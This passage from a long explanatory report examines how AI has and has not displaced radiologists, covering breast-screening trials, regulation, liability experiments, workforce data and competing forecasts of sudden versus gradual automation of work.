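Simulations have two weaknesses that live studies avoid. When the software flags a scan that both radiologists passed, researchers often can't tell whether it was right, because nobody called the woman back. Simulations also assume that radiologists would read scans the same way if they knew the software's result, but they may defer to it. Software can also behave differently on new scans. When Google's system ran on 9,266 current cases at 12 sites, without affecting anyone's care, the researchers had to reset its threshold because the new scans differed from the old ones.

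### Where the routine has changed

Routine use began in Copenhagen in November 2021, and the region relaxed its threshold the following May so that one radiologist could read more of the scans alone. The Region of Southern Denmark has been preparing to introduce AI based on its simulation. The Korean company Lunit announced in September 2026 that its software would act as the second reader at some facilities in Stockholm, according to Hall (2026) in *The Reading Room Podcast*. In the same month, Vara said it had obtained CE certification, the approval medical devices need for sale in the European Union, for software that can report a mammogram as normal without a radiologist looking at it.

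England is running a trial first. The UK government announced the EDITH trial in February 2025 in *World-leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched*. It was due to start that April, according to the BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin*, but the first site, in Cambridgeshire, only began in November 2026. The trial costs £10 million and lasts three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

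The plan is in the trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025). About 30 centres will screen 660,000 women, and chance will decide which of three methods each centre uses on a given clinic day:

- Two people read every scan, as now.
- One person reads the scan and the AI acts as the second reader.
- The AI scores the scan first, and then one person reads it if the risk is low and two if it is high.

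The researchers are testing whether either AI method finds at least one more cancer per 1,000 women, and whether it adds no more than two call-backs per 1,000. Those results will come at the end of the trial, before anyone has counted the interval cancers. The last participants will join in late 2028 and British women are screened every three years, so the full interval cancer results can't arrive before the end of 2031. Xinhua reports that the health service will change its routine only if the evidence shows that AI-assisted reading is as safe and effective as the current method.

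Breast screening has adopted AI much more slowly than stroke care, partly because mistakes take longer to discover. A stroke team finds out within the hour whether an alert was right, but a missed breast cancer may take years to appear in a woman who seemed healthy when she was screened.

### What the rules allow

European guidelines recommend double reading, and Hovda and colleagues interpret the European Union's AI Act as requiring human oversight of AI decisions in health care. They therefore think that a programme can currently replace at most one of the two readers, but that regulators might later let software clear low-risk scans alone, depending on how they define oversight. Danish guidelines forbid replacing radiologists entirely. Germany's binding national guideline requires two independent radiologists, so Vara's certificate lets the company sell software that reads scans alone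 but does not by itself let the German programme stop using human readers.

Liability is less settled. A radiologist who reads a scan can be asked why they judged it normal, but there is no such person when software clears a scan alone. A woman whose cancer the software missed might have a claim against the manufacturer, the hospital or the screening programme. Eisemann and colleagues and the Spanish team both list the legal consequences among the questions that need more work before programmes remove human readers.

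### How much time it saves

A 45% cut in readings saves fairly little of radiologists' time because screening scans are quick to read. At one minute each, the 90,000 readings in the invented example take 1,500 hours, a little over a year's work for one radiologist. The scans that AI removes are also quicker to read than the rest. In PRAIM, those tagged normal made up 59% of the AI group's scans but only about 46% of the reading time.

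Hovda and colleagues calculated that replacing one of the two readers with AI throughout Norway would save 3.3 of the 70.7 radiologist posts at the country's breast centres, or about 4.5%. The radiologists spend most of their time on other work, including examining women who have symptoms. They also spend about an hour on each woman they call back. If the call-back rate rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra appointments would take 4.6 posts, which is more than the AI would save. Even a rise of 0.7 percentage points, as in the Spanish study, would use up about two-fifths of the saving.

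The Royal College of Radiologists' *Real potential but not a quick fix* welcomes EDITH but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists. Finding more cancers may turn out to be a better reason to use the software than easing that shortage.

### The United States, with one reader

In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading for AI to replace. The 100,000 women in the example need 100,000 readings, and software that acts as a second reader or selects scans for a second reading does not reduce that number. It can still help radiologists find more cancers. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a South Korean study of single reading in which radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without it, with no significant change in the call-back rate. An American hospital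 could buy the software for that benefit, but it would need as many radiologists as before.

American radiologists have already tried an older generation of software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. Researchers tested it for much of two decades, and interest faded because it did not make radiologists more accurate.

The large saving in the United States would come only from software that clears scans alone. If it cleared 60%, radiologists would read 40,000 scans instead of 100,000. European certification does not cover US sales, so a manufacturer would need FDA permission. Amy Patel, who runs a breast centre in Missouri, asked on the podcast whether the evidence and regulations were strong enough to justify removing the human reader, and worried that an algorithm might drift in unintended ways.

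Another panellist, Wendie Berg of the University of Pittsburgh, raised the issue of pay. Many US breast radiologists are now paid according to the volume and value of the work they complete, and most of their credit for that work comes from screening mammograms. If software took the easy scans, radiologists would be left with the complicated cases and would earn much less for a day's work unless the payment rules changed.

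## Radiologists' jobs since the 2016 forecast that AI would replace them

Triage software leaves radiologists with as many scans to read as before, and breast-screening software removes only some of the readings. A well-known 2016 forecast had led people to expect far more. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a pioneer of neural networks, said in remarks quoted in *Is the Singularity Near?* that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, because it would get far more experience. He added that it might take ten years, but that there were already plenty of radiologists.

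The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that Yoshua Bengio and Rich Sutton, the two AI researchers on stage with Hinton, did not object. Gans separates Hinton's prediction, that AI would take over diagnosis from images, from his advice to stop training radiologists. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise, but the advice also depended on what else radiologists do and how many scans doctors would order. Hinton's five years ended in 2021 and his ten in late 2026. One commenter in the forum thread *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* took November 2026 as the final test.

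### What Hinton has said since

In May 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* quotes his newer view that AI makes radiologists "a whole lot more efficient".

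Hinton went further in a June 2026 interview, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), and called it "a bad prediction". He said he was wrong mainly because cheaper reading leads doctors to order more scans and because he had misunderstood the job. He had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who didn't much like people and only interpreted scans. He still expects AI to eventually read nearly all scans, with radiologists helping on a few tricky ones and continuing their other work. He said he didn't know for sure whether there would be more or fewer radiologists.

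Some of the 2016 forecast holds up if it is limited to image analysis, but the advice to stop training radiologists does not, because it made sense only if reading scans was nearly the whole job.

### Devices, posts and pay

In 2016, 25 AI radiology products were on the US market, according to the news site Issue Number One. By February 2026, the FDA had authorised 1,357 AI-enabled medical devices, including 1,041 for radiology, according to *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026), a CNN article reposted by GRASP Lab, a robotics group at the University of Pennsylvania.

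The authorisation of AI tools is a poor measure of how widely they are used. About a quarter of US hospitals were using such imaging tools in 2022, according to Pew's *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025). Around 30% of US radiologists used AI in their routine work in 2025. So the first two of the four dates, for a usable tool and for routine use somewhere, had passed by about 2020, but AI had not changed most radiologists' work by 2025.

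The American College of Radiology's *An Ongoing Partnership* reports that the number of US radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. Diagnostic radiology programmes offered a record 1,208 training posts in 2025, 4% more than the year before, and vacancy rates were at an all-time high. Radiology was the second-best-paid medical specialty, with average pay of $520,000. Gans takes these figures from the writer Deena Mousa, who reports that pay has risen by over 48% since 2015. Consumer prices rose by about 36% in that time, so the real increase was closer to 9%.

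The CNN article also cites a Bureau of Labor Statistics projection of 5% growth "in radiology" between 2024 and 2034, against 3% for all occupations, but doesn't make clear whether that means radiologists or the technologists who operate the scanners. The two are easy to confuse. For example, *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) uses Hinton's forecast, which was about radiologists, to introduce a shortage of about 600 imaging technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area.

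Britain is short of radiologists too. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* puts the shortfall of consultants at 32%, and at 43% in small acute hospitals. The money spent on outsourced reading and temporary staff would have paid more than 3,000 full-time consultants, more than the whole shortfall. But twice as many departments froze recruitment in 2025 as in 2024. The College bases the shortfall on its estimate of how many radiologists patients need, which may be more than hospitals can afford to hire.

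By all of these measures, Hinton's 2016 forecast did not come true within the time he gave. Over the following decade, radiologists' pay rose and posts went unfilled.

### More scans for each radiologist

US radiologists were reading more scans each year before deep learning arrived. *Workload of radiologists in United States in 2006-2007 and trends since 1991-1992* found that the average full-time radiologist handled 14,900 procedures a year in 2006–07, up 34% in 15 years. Caseloads rose roughly 31% from 2018, or almost 5% a year, according to Radiology Business' *Imaging volumes continue rising, but not all radiologists shouldering the same burden*. The number of radiologists grew only about 1.8% a year between 2014 and 2023.

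The busiest quarter of radiologists took on most of the extra work. They read about 31% more studies than in 2018, mostly by working nearly 20% more shifts. They read only about 9% more studies per shift (1.31 ÷ 1.20 = 1.09). David Larson, a radiologist, told Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that scan volumes are rising faster than radiologists can read them, so patients are waiting longer for reports.

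Hinton's explanation, that demand is elastic, requires AI to have made reading scans cheaper. There is little sign that it did, with only 30% of radiologists using AI routinely and the number of scans growing long before AI arrived. The aging population is a better explanation. Older people have at least twice as much imaging as everyone else, and baby boomers have begun to turn 65 in large numbers. Eric Christensen, a health economist, told Issue Number One that emergency doctors also use scans as a shortcut when they don't have time for a full examination. Some order scans to protect themselves from lawsuits.

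Rising demand can also hide displacement. Where posts stand empty, managers respond to a tool that saves 5% of radiologists' hours by dropping a few vacancies, and the headcount stays the same. In *Most organizations using AI for radiology are unsure of its ROI*, Murphy quotes an observer who says that most organisations use AI to keep up with volume and often benefit by delaying hiring. Delayed hiring is displacement by the definition used here, but nobody has estimated how much of it there has been.

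### Tools that look for one thing

A more basic reason, according to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* in Works in Progress, is that most models look for a single finding in one kind of image, such as rib fractures on a chest CT. A radiologist would need dozens of them to cover a day's work and would get back a list of separate answers instead of a description of the scan. Models also tend to do worse in hospitals than on the benchmarks where they beat people.

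AI tools that look for a single finding can add to radiologists' work. Azeem Alam, a radiologist in training in London, described a lung nodule tool that finds nine false nodules for every real one. He said his clinical director wants an explanation of why each false one is false. EMJ's *Health + AI Tech Show* (2026) reports his comments along with a 2024 survey of British clinical directors. More than half said AI had made no significant difference to their department's workload and 37% said AI had increased it, so at most about one in eight saw a reduction. Andrew Moriarity, who runs a radiology practice in Michigan and calls himself an AI optimist, also says AI has added to his work: "I have to make more decisions every single day because of the AI."

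The number of scans rose while the hours radiologists spent on each one barely fell, so more radiologists were needed. This is probably the main reason AI has not displaced them so far.

Mousa also argues that radiologists spend only a minority of their time on diagnosis, about a third according to Gans. But Curtis Langlotz of Stanford averaged two observational studies and got 66.7%, though his category includes performing procedures and the studies covered only 14 Canadian radiologists and one trainee specialist. The co-founder of a company that sells reporting software estimates that reporting alone takes 75–80% of the day. Even if diagnosis takes only a third of radiologists' time, hospitals could do the same work with a third fewer hours if AI took over all of it. The other tasks therefore limit how far displacement can go but don't explain why it hasn't started.

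### Regulators, insurers and juries

No autonomous AI reads scans for US radiology departments. Keen reports in *Automation, not replacement* that the radiologist Nancy Pham told a conference that the only autonomous product the FDA has cleared checks for diabetic eye disease. In Europe, a product called ChestLink can already identify normal chest X-rays by itself. American insurers are reluctant to cover automated diagnosis because one fault could harm many patients at once, while a careless radiologist harms them one at a time. Mousa adds that manufacturers need new approval for a model after retraining it. These obstacles explain why radiologists still look at every scan, but not why AI has saved them so little time on each one.

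Liability may help explain that. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes an experiment in which 282 people acted as jurors in an invented lawsuit. A radiologist had missed a brain bleed that AI had correctly flagged, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan only after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it before and after seeing the AI's result. Jurors sided against the radiologist about 22 percentage points more often in the first version. The study appeared in Nature Health in March 2026, according to Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

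An earlier experiment tested what happens when the radiologist and the AI disagree. 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the share of participants who sided with the patient:

| What the AI did | Missed brain bleed | Missed lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Found what the radiologist missed | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| Missed it too | 50.0% | 65.2% |
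| Missed it too, and jurors learned how often it misses things | 34.0% | 56.4% |

A radiologist who overrules the AI takes a legal risk, and the safest course is to read the scan twice, which uses up the time the AI might have saved. One of the researchers quoted in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) said that telling jurors the AI's error rate "made them more radiologist friendly".

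The participants read short summaries of invented cases, and real juries hear much more. Juries also can't be the main reason AI hasn't displaced radiologists, because judges in England decide negligence cases without a jury and radiologists there are just as scarce.

### An experiment on radiologists working with AI

One might still expect a good radiologist with a good AI to be faster and more accurate than either alone. The experiment with 227 radiologists mentioned at the start shows in detail why that didn't happen. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave them chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. They varied two things, whether the radiologist saw the AI's estimated probability of each condition, and whether the radiologist saw the patient's clinical history. This made four conditions, and three groups went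 through them differently:

| Radiologists | What each one read |
|---|---|
| 159 | 60 patients, 15 under each condition, none of them twice |
| 33 | The same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between repeats |
| 35 | 50 patients without AI, then the same 50 with it |

In the first design, memory of an earlier reading cannot influence the radiologist. The other two compare how the same radiologist judges the same patient with and without AI. Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy by agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists at another hospital, since many chest conditions have no definitive test.

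On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. The best possible combination of its predictions and theirs would have scored 0.88. But radiologists who saw the AI's predictions were no more accurate on average and took 4% longer. Their estimates moved 18% closer to its predictions, which helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and hurt when it was unsure. Seeing the patient's history, which the AI did not have, made the radiologists slightly more accurate.

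Agarwal and colleagues traced the problem to two mistakes in how radiologists combined the evidence. On average they behaved roughly according to this formula:

new log-odds = 0.88 × own log-odds + 0.26 × weight of the AI's evidence

The odds of a condition are the probability that it is present divided by the probability that it is absent. An ideal reader would set both weights to 1, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved. They also treated that evidence as independent of their own, though both came from the same X-ray.

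Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients. A radiologist has seen a faint shadow and puts this patient's risk at 10%, while the AI puts it at 30%. Taken alone, the AI's estimate multiplies the odds by (0.3 ÷ 0.7) ÷ (0.1 ÷ 0.9) = 3.86. Under the formula, her estimate rises to 17%. But if the AI's estimate was based on the shadow she had already taken into account, it adds no information, and she should have stayed at 10%. A radiologist whose only mistake was giving AI too little weight would still benefit from it. AI is harmful in some cases because radiologists also count the same evidence twice.

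Agarwal and colleagues then calculated whether the AI, a radiologist or both should decide each case, using one lung finding and assuming that a radiologist's reading costs $10. If missing the finding costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case alone. No matter how high that cost is, radiologists should be involved in at most 51% of cases, and in most of those they shouldn't see the AI's answer. The calculation covers one finding at a time, whereas a radiologist has to check an X-ray for everything.

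This experiment shows why giving radiologists AI has saved so little labour. People often cite it as a reason why radiologists' jobs are safe, but its results suggest taking them out of about half the cases. The AI was an academic model from 2019, so current software would probably justify removing them from more.

### Tools that nobody switched on

Alam also told the London panel that 35% of AI-assisted radiology tools end up unused 18 months after the contract is signed. EMJ gives no source for the figure, but it closely matches a finding from a University College London-led study of a £21 million programme to introduce AI diagnostic tools in English hospitals. *A third of hospital trusts not yet using AI tools* (Tanner, 2025) reports that 23 of the 66 hospital trusts, or 35%, did not have their systems running 18 months after the contracts were due to be complete.

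If that is where the 35% comes from, it measures late installation at hospitals in one programme, not how often radiologists tried tools and abandoned them. Alam says he and his colleagues ended up ignoring the nodule software, so some radiologists have abandoned tools, but it is unclear how common this is. Late installation is a weaker reason than abandonment to think radiologists' jobs are safe, because hospitals can install the tools later.

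### Software that drafts the whole report

Newer software can draft all or part of a radiologist's report, rather than only look for one finding. Rad AI's product writes the report's concluding summary from the radiologist's dictation. The company says this saves about an hour in a nine-hour shift, Imaging Technology News reports. Other systems, including the one that sped up chest X-ray reports in the Singapore study, draft the report from the images. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Generative AI in Radiology* (December 2026), the radiologist Nina Kottler discussed research findings that drafts for CT scans and X-rays improve both detection and efficiency.

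Some companies are building radiology practices around such tools. WKNO's *How AI is reshaping radiology* (September 2026) reported on new "AI-native" practices that claim to make radiologists more efficient and, in some cases, to diagnose patients better. The most useful evidence would be how many scans each of their radiologists reads in a shift, compared with radiologists at an ordinary practice with a similar mix of patients.

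Langlotz (2025), in *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, estimated what 15 kinds of AI could do to US radiologists' hours within five years. He relied on published evidence where it existed and on his own judgement where it didn't. His central estimate is 33% fewer hours, with a range from 14% to 49%. These are the assumptions that matter most:

| Use of AI | Scans | Assumed cut in reading work | Range |
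|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing normal scans alone | Mammograms | 50% | 30–60% |
| Clearing normal scans alone | X-rays | 40% | 30–50% |
| Clearing normal scans alone | All others | 3% | 1–5% |
| Drafting reports | All | 20% | 10–30% |
| Detecting abnormalities | X-rays | 5% | 0–15% |
| Triage | All | 1% | 0–5% |

Langlotz treats the effects as independent and multiplies them. For X-rays, software that clears some scans without a radiologist, drafts reports and helps detect abnormalities would leave 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 46% of the reading work. For CT scans, clearing and drafting would leave 0.97 × 0.80 = 78%. The detection and triage tools that radiologists already have contribute almost nothing to the saving. Nearly all of it depends on report drafting, for which he found only one estimate, a 15% gain on X-rays, and on letting software clear scans alone, which US regulators have not yet allowed.

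Langlotz still thinks job losses are unlikely because he expects growth in scans to more than offset the hours saved, but the arithmetic doesn't fully support him. If hours are cut by 33%, scan volume has to grow by 49% in five years (1 ÷ 0.67 = 1.49), or about 8% a year, to bring them back to their original level. At the recent rate of about 5% a year, volume would grow by 28%, and radiologists' hours would fall by 14%. His conclusion holds comfortably only at the low end of his range, where volume needs to grow by 3% a year.

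His other arguments are stronger. He calls the projections the upper end of what is likely, because hospitals will adopt the tools in stages and some will never adopt all of them. Existing shortages could also absorb a fall in hours. Britain has about 68 consultants for every 100 the Royal College says it needs, so it would still have too few if AI cut the need by 14%.

Growth in scans may slow, however. The Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute, a US research body, has projected the supply of radiologists and the use of imaging to 2055, according to Applied Radiology's *Studies Shed Light on Future Radiologist Workforce Shortage* (2025). Rad365's *The Radiologist Shortage, By the Numbers*, a blog post by a company that sells scan-reading services, gives the results as a 16.9–26.9% rise in imaging use and a 25.7% rise in the number of radiologists if training posts stay flat. Both work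 out to less than 1% a year. If the number of scans grew that slowly while AI cut the work per scan by a third, radiologists' total hours would fall by about 30% in five years.

The forecast that AI would replace radiologists by a set date was therefore wrong, but AI could still displace them later. Gans compares radiologists to a canary in a coal mine, and takes their survival as a reason to be confident that AI won't displace people in other jobs. But translators lost work in the same decade, and most of the software radiologists have worked with so far looks for one finding at a time.

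The advice about training is harder to judge now than in 2016. A doctor who starts the five years of US radiology training in 2026 will finish in 2031, just as the period Langlotz modelled ends. The training may also get worse. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, warns of "never-skilling", in which trainees who always see the AI's answer never learn to read scans well enough to notice its mistakes. She suggests that trainees interpret each image before seeing the AI's findings.

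## Sudden and sectoral, or gradual: the competing accounts

A doctor deciding in 2026 whether to train as a radiologist needs two forecasts: how good the software will be in 2031, and how much of the work hospitals will have handed to it by then. Hinton's 2016 forecast did not separate the two, and neither does much of the wider argument over whether AI will suddenly disrupt one occupation after another or spread slowly through all of them. Researchers who agree about how good the software will be can still disagree about how much workplaces will use it.

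### Waves in software engineering

The case for sudden jumps in ability rests largely on work by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, gave leading models 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. The shortest took a skilled person a second and the longest 30 hours. They then fitted a curve for each model:

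chance of success = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The model's "time horizon", *h*, is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds, and o3 (2025) had one of 110 minutes. Horizons doubled about every seven months.

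Models' success rates fall steeply as tasks get longer. To succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%, a model needed tasks four to six times shorter. One explanation is that errors compound. A model that gets 99% of steps right finishes only 37% of tasks with 100 steps, while one that gets 99.9% right finishes 90%. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) argues that a constant risk of failure for each minute of human work explains METR's results well. If the risk were exactly constant, tasks would need to be only about three times shorter to raise success from 50% to 80%, so success rates actually fall somewhat less steeply than a constant risk implies.

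On a steep curve, a modest improvement in reliability takes AI from usually failing to usually succeeding at a whole group of tasks. People who do those tasks for a living would have little warning.

METR's tasks are tidier than most work, and a computer can score each of them. Models did worse on "messier" tasks, where they had to seek out information or got no clear feedback, though they improved at about the same rate on these as on the less messy ones. The human times also come from people new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on some of METR's own code fixes, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code.

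The newest measurements are much less certain. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described its expanded set of tasks as "nearly saturated". *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis, found a kink in the relation between length and difficulty for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes. METR's evidence for the trend is therefore good up to about a working day and weak beyond that.

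### Tides in ordinary office work

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran a similar analysis on a much wider range of work. They started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation, and kept tasks that involve text and that a language model could speed up by at least 10%, leaving 6,648 tasks and 12,078 concrete examples. Five language models from a pool of 41 answered each example. People with experience of the work then gave the answers over 60,000 ratings, from 1 to 9, based on how a manager would see them.

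A score of 7 means the manager could use the answer without edits, 8 matches an average worker and 9 beats one. Across all models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 49.7% at least 8, and 27% scored 9. The fitted curve has the same S-shape as METR's:

chance of success = σ(α + β × log₁₀ *T*)

*T* is the time the task takes a person, and α sets the overall level. For a score of 7 or more, β is −0.27, a very flat slope. A task ten times as long multiplies the odds of success by e^(−0.27), or 0.76, so a 60% chance (odds of 1.5 to 1) falls to 53.4% (odds of 1.15 to 1).

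Newer models improved success rates by about the same amount on tasks of every length. The best models' success rates rose by 7.9 to 10 percentage points a year between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, they rose from about 60% to over 70%.

The table applies each study's slope and pace of improvement to a hypothetical model. The model with the steep slope starts with a one-hour horizon, which grows tenfold in 23 months if it doubles every seven months. The model with the flat slope starts with a 60% success rate on tasks that take an hour and a half, the rate the best models had in 2024 in the MIT study.

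| Human time for the task | METR slope, at the start | METR slope, 23 months later | MIT slope, at the start | MIT slope, 23 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 88% | 98% | 67% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 88% | 61% | 76% |
| 10 hours | 12% | 50% | 55% | 71% |
| 100 hours | 2% | 12% | 48% | 65% |

With the steep slope, success on one-hour and ten-hour tasks rises by 38 points in under two years, while success on tasks of other lengths changes much less. Mertens and colleagues call this pattern "crashing waves". With the flat slope, success rises by 13 to 17 points on tasks of every length, a pattern they call "rising tides".

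The MIT study reports a faster doubling time than METR, 2.7 months against seven, because its success rates fall more slowly as tasks get longer. On its curve, a model's success rate has to rise only about two percentage points to match its old score on tasks twice as long, compared with about 14 on METR's. This difference in slope makes it meaningless to compare doubling times across the two studies. Mertens and colleagues warn about the effect of slope and prefer to measure progress by the yearly rise in success rates.

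Legal tasks scored lowest of the 22 groups, with 49.8% of answers usable without edits. The group had only 600 ratings, so the figure has a margin of error of four points, but the next lowest group scored five points higher. Computing tasks scored 55.6%. US statistics put translators in a group with artists and journalists, and that group scored 57.4%. Health professionals' tasks scored 64.9%, but that covers their written work, not reading scans.

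If the trend continued, the best models would do 88–97% of these tasks to a minimally sufficient standard by 2030. Mertens and colleagues treat this as a fast scenario because growth in computing power may slow. They also tested only what models can do when given all the information they need. Finding that information and fitting the tool into a workplace (the "last mile") costs money, and small firms may not find it worthwhile.

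### Why the two studies disagree

Mertens and colleagues tried several explanations for why their curve is flatter than METR's. METR's test includes tasks of a few seconds, which models nearly always get right, and theirs does not. But when they refitted METR's data without the shortest tasks, the slope changed only from −1.08 to −0.99. Raters may also have misjudged how long tasks take, which would flatten the curve, but their estimates would typically have had to be off by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap. Mertens and colleagues find the kind of work the most plausible explanation, because a bug fix either works or doesn't, while a manager can accept an imperfect memo.

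The same translation software, used on the same texts, seems to bring sudden change for one client and gradual change for another, depending on the quality each requires. In the Welocalize test, Google's raw drafts of marketing copy contained 0.09 severe errors per segment. If errors fall at random and a client rejects any text with a severe one, about 41% of ten-segment texts would pass, but only 1% of fifty-segment texts. A client who just wants the gist would accept nearly all of them, whatever their length.

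The design of the MIT study probably flattened its curve too. Each prompt had to contain all the information needed for the task, and models had to answer in 700 words or fewer. Much of the difficulty of a five-day task comes from gathering the material, keeping track of it and working with other people. The task loses most of that difficulty when it becomes a one-paragraph prompt with a two-page answer. Mertens and colleagues point out that a word limit should hurt long tasks more, which would make the curve steeper, but it doesn't offset the help that the prompt gives. Neither curve is likely to hold for a whole occupation.

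### Electric motors and the case for slow adoption

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case that AI will change workplaces slowly. It distinguishes between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products that apply them, and the adoption of those products by people and organisations. Each happens at its own speed, and only adoption affects the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, so "normal" is not meant to be dismissive. They expect AI's effects to unfold over decades because organisations, laws and habits change slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

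Proponents of the gradual account draw on the economic historian Paul David, who asked in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) why computers had not yet raised productivity. He answered that electricity had not raised it at first either. Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories. They took about another twenty years to reach half.

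Early adopters of electric power mostly replaced the steam engine with one large motor that turned the same overhead shafts and belts. That saved some fuel. The larger gains came later, when each machine had its own motor. Factories could then arrange machines in the order of the work, on one floor, and stop one without stopping the rest. The new layout needed new buildings, and owners with working steam plants had little reason to scrap them. Manufacturing productivity began to rise quickly only in the 1920s.

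A law firm that adds software to document review but still bills by the hour is much like the factory that put a motor on its old shaft. In David's account, the cost of reorganising caused the delay, and firms also have to reorganise their work to get much from AI. The analogy is weaker on cost, because a factory owner had to pay for a building, while a manager can change who checks a translation by sending an email.

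OpenAI has an interest in quick adoption, but its *Mapping Europe's AI Workforce Opportunity* accepts that licensing systems and local institutions shape how fast jobs change.

### The hardest remaining task

Another argument for slow change applies even in a workplace that adopts AI at once. If a job needs several tasks and AI can do all but one, the remaining one limits how much the worker can produce. When AI takes no time over its share, the arithmetic is simple:

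output per worker = 1 ÷ share of the work left to people

| Share of working time that AI takes over | Output per worker, compared with before |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 100% | no limit |

Making AI faster or better at the tasks it already does adds almost nothing. Larger gains come only when it takes over another task, and the first tasks it takes over add the least. This is the time-based version of the Gans and Goldfarb argument described at the start, in which workers spend the hours they save on the remaining tasks and do them better.

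Supporters of slow change cite this argument, but it also implies that the slow change would end suddenly. Output per worker rises by half when AI's share of the tasks goes from 25% to 50%, and it doubles when the share goes from 90% to 95%. Once AI takes over the last task, the worker is no longer needed.

It also weakens a conclusion of the MIT study. Mertens and colleagues infer that workers are unlikely to be taken by surprise, because success on tasks rises gradually. But if a finished piece of work needs ten tasks, and the AI gets each one right independently, a 70% success rate on tasks means it completes 3% of the pieces without help. At 90% it completes 35%, and at 97% it completes 74%. A steady rise in success on tasks can therefore produce a rapid rise in the share of work the AI completes alone. In practice failures are not independent, since a piece that is hard in one respect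 is often hard in others, and this makes the jump smaller but does not remove it.

The argument that a bottleneck task protects a job holds only as long as someone is willing to pay for that task and the job can't be split. Employers and customers sometimes decide to skip the task. A client who publishes raw machine translation, for example, has dropped the checking that a person used to do. In the inflection point theory that Qiao, Rui and Xiong proposed for translators, demand also falls because clients go straight to the software. Even when the task is still done, a firm can give the remaining work from ten jobs to two people.

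### The case that language models spread faster

The main reason to doubt the comparison with electrification is that language models need no new buildings and, for most uses, no installation. A worker can start using one in a browser without asking anyone.

Use of AI has grown very quickly. Among employed euro area consumers surveyed by the European Central Bank, 44% use AI at least weekly and about 18% use it daily (Business Quarter, *Euro area workplace AI adoption reaches 44%*, 2026). *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) reports that the share of Danish firms using AI rose from 15% in 2023 to 43% in 2025. Electric motors took four decades to spread as much. Even litigators, who were slow to adopt predictive coding, have adopted generative AI much faster.

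US firms look slower to adopt AI in official figures. The share of businesses telling the Census Bureau that they had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, according to Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*. When the bureau asked about AI in any business function, the share rose to about 18%, a larger increase than over the preceding two years.

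In *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia, 69% of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Narayanan and Kapoor could cite this as evidence for their account, because firms have probably not reorganised around a tool that people use for 1.5 hours a week. Their opponents can reply that the tools of 2026 require less reorganisation than the chatbots of 2023, since they can carry out longer pieces of work by themselves.

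The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the fastest change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 10, 2026), all the forecasters expect a "superhuman AI researcher" some time in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define this as the point when an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work by the end of 2027.

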